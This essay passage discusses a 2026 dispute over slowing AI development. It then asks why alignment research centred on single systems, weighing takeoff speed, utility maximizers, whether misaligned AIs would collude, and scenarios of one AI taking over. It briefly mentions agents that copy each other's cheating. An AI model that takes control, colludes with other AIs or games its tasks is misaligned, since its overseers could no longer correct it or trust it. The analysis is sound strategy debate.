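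### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

In July 2026, senior employees of several leading AI companies signed a statement about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and asked the US government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that the whole industry must improve its models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day.

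Within a week, four chatbot subscribers had sued all four companies. They argue that rivals who agree to progress more slowly than they would under competition give customers less for their money (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press, 2026). They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Nor do they object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone, and that private agreements between powerful companies make this more likely.

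Under US antitrust law, separate companies may lawfully reach the same decision, so the important question is usually whether they made an agreement. So the law can allow the kind of restraint Fudenberg and Koh describe, in which each firm slows down because it expects the other to. But firms need information about each other to sustain that restraint, and exchanging it privately could look like evidence of an agreement. Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work need not wait for an antitrust waiver.

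Some critics distrust the companies' motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would benefit the leader. This is a reason for someone other than the companies to set the pace, but it doesn't show that a slowdown would be a mistake.

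The US government chose a different course at the end of September, when President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The accord covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump also rejected calls to cooperate with China on AI safety (The Star, 2026, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*). Even a perfect agreement among American companies would leave the rivalry with China in place.

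Amodei has since proposed stricter rules in a second essay. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the rules include a legal speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and outside evaluators who work inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. Those evaluators could see unreleased systems, which would address the secrecy that Fudenberg and Koh consider a major obstacle to restraint. They could do this before anyone has solved alignment, but they would still need tests that distinguish dangerous systems from safe ones.

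## Which belief justified the focus on a single system

Most researchers had chosen to study one AI system at a time well before companies and governments began arguing about slowing down. Critics sometimes trace this choice to the beliefs that one AI would suddenly improve itself past every rival and that it would behave like a utility maximizer. If the critics are right, the focus on a single system should have lost its justification as people gave up those beliefs.

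But people can start something for one reason and have a different reason to continue. Someone who moves to a city for a job that falls through may still have good reason to stay. So the beliefs that led researchers to focus on a single system may not be the ones that support that focus.

### Dropping one belief at a time

A person might believe that takeoff will be sudden and leave one AI in charge, that powerful AIs will be utility maximizers, and that many misaligned AIs would be no safer than one. The table shows what happens to the four meanings of "first" when this person gives up some of these beliefs and keeps the rest.

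| Belief dropped | Necessary | Before other work | Nearly sufficient | Best work for the next researcher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | Yes | Strong case | Close to true, if the AI's principal is decent | Strong case |
| **Sudden takeoff** | Yes | Weaker case | No | Depends on what others are working on |
| **Utility maximizers** | Yes | Slightly weaker case | No change | Strong case, but for different research |
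| **Many are no safer than one** | Yes | No change | No change | No change |
| **Sudden takeoff and "no safer than one"** | No | Weak case | No | Possibly, since aligned AIs would still be useful allies |

Sudden takeoff matters most to the view that aligning one AI is nearly sufficient. If a sudden takeoff leaves one AI in charge, nobody has to manage many AIs with rival owners, so aligning that AI solves almost every problem except who controls it. In a gradual takeoff, the owners of aligned AIs can still compete, fight or attempt coups.

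If many misaligned AIs would be as dangerous as one, alignment is necessary even without a sudden takeoff. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who wrote an influential argument for worrying about AI, takes a similar view in *Commentary on AGI Safety from First Principles*. He doesn't want his argument to depend on a takeoff of less than a month, and doesn't think it matters much whether takeoff lasts a month or a decade. That leaves open a takeoff lasting a century, which Byrnes thought would be slow enough.

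Giving up the belief that AI systems will be utility maximizers changes less. Dafoe, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, locates the danger in "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". A system can optimize strongly for a badly chosen objective without being a utility maximizer. Giving up the belief does change which research is worth doing, because theories about ideal agents become less useful and methods that researchers can test on existing models become more useful.

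The fourth row shows no change because someone who expects one AI to take over doesn't need the belief that many misaligned AIs would be no safer than one. But for someone who expects a gradual takeoff, most of the argument depends on that belief. Suppose two people both think it has a 60% chance of being true, and both accept the argument's other premises.

| | Expects sudden takeoff | Expects gradual takeoff |
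|---|---|---|
| **Chance that one AI ends up in charge** | 90% | 20% |
| **Chance that alignment is necessary** | 96% | 68% |
| **The same, if no single AI can end up in charge** | 60% | 60% |
| **The same, if many misaligned AIs would keep each other in check** | 90% | 20% |

Both people think alignment is probably necessary, but for different reasons. The person who expects a gradual takeoff would mostly change their mind if misaligned AIs turned out to restrain each other. No experiment has yet tested that directly.

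### Do idealized agents come back in?

Someone might stop assuming that AIs are utility maximizers and then rely on that assumption again without noticing. For example, the argument that misaligned AIs could merge depends on each AI having values that can be weighed and added together.

The argument from code inspection still assumes ideal agents, though not necessarily utility maximizers. A program that searches for a proof that its partner will stay silent only follows a rule, so it doesn't need a utility function. But it does need a partner whose behaviour it can prove from the code, and nobody can do that for a large neural network.

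The arguments from colonial history and from the sheer number of AIs don't have this problem, but they make an alliance plausible rather than nearly certain. Someone who rejects ideal agents should therefore be less confident that many misaligned AIs are no safer than one. If the person who expects a gradual takeoff lowers the probability of that claim from 60% to 40%, the probability that alignment is necessary falls from 68% to 52%. That is still high enough to justify a lot of research, but it makes the case for the alternatives much stronger.

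### Does a gradual takeoff weaken the case for starting early?

Hanson has argued for years that the focus on a single system depends on a belief in fast takeoff, or "foom". Hanson (2017), in *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, compares AIs to companies, cities and nations, which are more powerful and, he says, smarter than most individuals. None has destroyed the world. Outsiders control them mostly through law, competition, social norms and politics, without approving their actions in advance or knowing their motives in detail. Hanson asks why this shouldn't also work for AIs. Since people know so little about what future AIs will be like, he would mostly wait and deal with problems later.

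Hanson's main exception is "foom", a sudden takeoff by one AI. In this scenario, a small team finds an innovation that helps its AI find more innovations. Within hours or months, the AI is better than the rest of the world combined at stealing resources or improving itself. Law and competition can't restrain it, so safety depends more on whether its original design was safe. Hanson thinks this scenario is unlikely. The only other main reason he sees for society to worry now is a wish to keep all future generations under tight control, which he considers very hard and not obviously worth doing.

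Dai replied in *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* with four reasons that don't require foom:

1. Property rights may not hold up when AIs are far more capable than people.
2. Alignment may make AIs costlier to design and run, so if the first human-level AIs are misaligned, aligned ones may never catch up.
3. A change that seems slow to AIs may be quick for people, who could lose most of the economy before they solve the problem.
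4. Superintelligent AIs may be able to change people's beliefs and values through propaganda or clever arguments, so even secure property might not protect them.

The second reason matters especially in a gradual takeoff with many competitors. A participant in the discussion objected that developers will build in control anyway, because a completely uncontrollable AI is useless. This objection holds for obvious failures, but not for the hidden ones that Christiano expects customers to tolerate.

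Hanson answered that speed mattered less than whether there would be enough warning and whether people could then move resources to the problem fast enough. Money saved today can grow in the meantime, and researchers will know more later. He thought solving problems depends mostly on the total resources devoted to them, not on time.

Another participant guessed that, in software, output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that rule, using logarithms to base 10, 100 researchers working for 20 years produce 20 × 2 = 40 units. If 10,000 researchers start later and work for 5 years, they produce 5 × 4 = 20 units, which is half the output for 25 times the labour.

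But some problems need only one breakthrough, which a small team could make alone. Suppose each team has a 1% chance per year of making it. Ten teams working for 20 years have an 87% chance that at least one succeeds, while 100 teams working for 5 years have a 99% chance. In this case it is better to wait, provided the extra teams appear.

Dai doubted that they would. A funder can save money and spend it later, but a researcher who puts off alignment work doesn't create more researchers for the future. Dai also thought that the safest approaches might require answers to philosophical questions that could take a century. Hanson doubted that such answers would help much and expected more progress once people could study real systems.

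A gradual takeoff therefore weakens the case for early work only if it brings clear warnings and people can do most of the research late, and even then alignment would be necessary.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which describes Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) give a reason to start early however fast takeoff is. For many risks, they would release a technology in stages, watch for problems and fix them. They don't think this is acceptable for risks that could significantly harm humanity. Their example is the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation that a nuclear weapon would ignite the atmosphere, because no one could run the experiment first and respond to the result.

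However, they concentrate on abilities they can see coming and leave more speculative ones for later. In doing so, they accept part of Hanson's argument, since research on an AI nobody can yet describe may turn out to be useless.

People may also work on alignment early because of the possibility of a sudden takeoff, even if they expect a gradual one. A participant in the discussion with Hanson pointed out that a gradual takeoff would attract much more funding later, so today's money might do more good if spent preparing for a sudden one. Suppose early work cuts the risk of disaster by 5 percentage points in a sudden takeoff but by only 1 point in a gradual one. If a sudden takeoff has a 20% chance, it accounts for 0.2 × 5 = 1 point of the expected benefit, more than the 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points from a gradual one.

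### What researchers gave as their reasons

In 2017, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that people were neglecting futures with many powerful agents. The writer pointed out that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had 319 Amazon reviews, while Hanson's *Age of Em*, about an economy of many digital minds, had 30. These counts are some evidence of what interested readers, but little evidence of why researchers chose their subject.

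An alignment researcher replied that people should by default expect many superintelligent systems, and that a single dominant one was unlikely. The researcher didn't think this made much difference to the importance of alignment. The main change in a world of many AIs would be that aligned ones had to be closely competitive with misaligned ones, or else people would need new institutions. The critic had mentioned arms races as a neglected problem, but the researcher considered them a standard argument for working on alignment, because without competitive pressure people could take their time over it.

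The critic answered that if no AI can quickly take over, developers can build many and weed out the bad ones. But the institutions that govern a world of many AIs might have to be right the first time, which is a good reason to work on them early. The argument about weeding out AIs is weaker because it assumes that developers can tell which ones are bad, and learning to do that is part of alignment research.

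So at least one alignment researcher defended the focus in 2017 without expecting a single AI to take over. Dai also told Hanson that Christiano didn't think foom was highly likely but still considered alignment urgent. Even Yudkowsky, who is closely associated with sudden takeoff, did not think only about single AIs. He co-wrote a 2014 paper on how programs could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma by proving things about each other's code.

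However, belief in a sudden takeoff clearly influenced some people, such as the forum questioner who had believed for years that takeoff would be fast and therefore unipolar. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint* reports that people in AI safety commonly say they want to ensure that the first AGI is intent-aligned. Concern about the first AGI in particular makes most sense if it will decide what happens afterwards. In a gradual takeoff, the tenth AGI could do just as much damage as the first. The essay itself favours a different goal, partly because alignment could help a few people concentrate power.

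The DeepMind paper gives another kind of reason. Shah and colleagues divide risks into four areas: misuse by people, misalignment, honest mistakes by AIs, and structural risks. They concentrate on misuse and misalignment, and set structural risks aside because each one often needs its own solution and because an AI developer can do less about problems that require new norms or institutions. A footnote classes most harms from multi/multi failures as structural risks.

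The paper acknowledges the critics. It cites both Critch and *Gradual Disempowerment* on people slowly losing control, and one of its authors, Dafoe, helped introduce the idea of structural risk. It also describes technical work as only half the picture and governance as "equally if not more important". It adds that better alignment methods would help with structural risks too, because regulators could then hold AIs to rules that are hard to state precisely.

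On this explanation, an AI company focuses on a single system because it can retrain its own model much more easily than it can reform an economy. That reason doesn't depend on sudden takeoff or utility maximizers. It is a sensible way to divide up work, but only if somebody else takes on the economy. The explanation can't show what motivated researchers twenty years earlier, and a company may also prefer to study problems that don't require it to slow down.

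Rohin Shah, the paper's first author, had considered the choice from an individual researcher's point of view in his newsletter. He compared Critch's Production Web with a similar story that presented the disaster as an alignment failure. He thought either much better coordination or much better alignment would make both stories implausible. His best guess was that alignment was the more useful subject for technical research at the time, other things being equal, but he thought it mattered more which subject interested the researcher.

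Critch strongly agreed that interest was important. He objected that almost everyone worried about extinction from AI worked on alignment and almost nobody worked on cooperation, but said he was not asking alignment researchers to stop. Shah later told Critch he had been persuaded that deciding which subject was better wasn't very important.

If interest matters that much, researchers' training may explain much of the focus on a single system. A machine-learning researcher knows how to change a model and measure the result, but may not know how to negotiate a treaty or design a regulator. Single-system work is also conceptually simpler, as Critch and Krueger acknowledge, so even a researcher who worried mainly about many AIs might begin with one.

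*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) argues that far fewer people work on alignment than outsiders suppose, and that the problem is solvable. Both points are reasons to prefer alignment to a crowded or hopeless field. But neglect isn't a reason to prefer it to work on cooperation between AIs, which by Critch's account had even fewer researchers.

Self-interest may also play a part. Hanson told Dai that most researchers call for more funding for their own field, so outsiders shouldn't simply believe them. Dai answered that Christiano could probably earn more in another job and was spending his own money on other people's alignment research. Apart from some small prizes, Dai was not paid to work on the problem. This is a fair answer for those two people, but it doesn't rule out the less obvious bias of thinking one's own subject is the important one.

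These documents show that some people who doubted sudden takeoff still defended the focus on a single system, and that several of their reasons didn't depend on their views about takeoff. The documents can't show how common each reason was, because they come from a handful of people who were mostly defending their own choices.

### What faster progress changes

Shah and colleagues distinguish "gradual" from "slow", though people often treat them as the same. They assume that general AI abilities won't make large jumps as computing power, data and research effort increase gradually, but they don't rule out large jumps over a short period of calendar time. If AIs take over the research, research effort could multiply within months, and abilities with it. The takeoff would look sudden to someone reading the news, even though a plot of ability against research effort would show a smooth curve.

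Some evidence supports the smooth curve. According to the paper, researchers have predicted scores on broad sets of tests to within 20 percentage points when computing power increases tenfold. Scores on single tasks sometimes jump, but rarely from chance to over 90% in one step.

Whether the curve would also be steep in calendar time depends partly on a number that the paper calls *r*, the returns to research. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computer chips, so that better software means more research. If *r* is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner. If it is below 1, each takes longer than the last. In a simple version of the paper's model, where the first doubling of software efficiency takes 12 months, small differences in *r* soon matter a great deal:

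| Returns to research | Time taken by the tenth doubling |
|---|---|
| ***r* = 0.83** | 35 months |
| ***r* = 1** | 12 months |
| ***r* = 1.2** | 3.4 months |

The best available data, from computer chess, give an estimate of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Estimates for several other kinds of software have medians above 1, but they are too uncertain to be conclusive. The model overestimates speed because it leaves out the computing power that experiments need, though holding the number of chips fixed has the opposite effect.

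Progress could be very fast even without this feedback. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century of technological progress in a decade once AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers. They expect this even if AI doesn't improve itself and computing power stops growing.

Faster progress weakens the case for waiting more than it weakens any other part of the debate. When Dai quoted Christiano's estimates of a 15% chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within twenty, Hanson called them "crazy extreme predictions" and offered to bet against them. He said that AGI wasn't remotely close and that he didn't believe people who saw signs of it. AI now writes most of the new code at the company studied by He and colleagues, and senior employees of leading AI companies have asked for help in slowing automated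 AI development.

Hanson wanted to wait until there were concrete signs of trouble and real systems to study. Researchers now have both, including agents that copy each other's cheating. So even someone who accepts his argument and still expects a gradual takeoff has good reason to stop waiting.

Faster progress may make both alignment and work on treaties and institutions more urgent, but it doesn't show which is more useful, or whether misaligned AIs would keep each other in check. But it could affect how many AIs matter. If abilities double once a year, a company with a six-month lead has an AI about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival's. If they double every month, the same lead makes it 64 times as capable. A takeoff that looked smooth to researchers could therefore still leave one AI in charge, unless rivals could copy the leader's methods within weeks.
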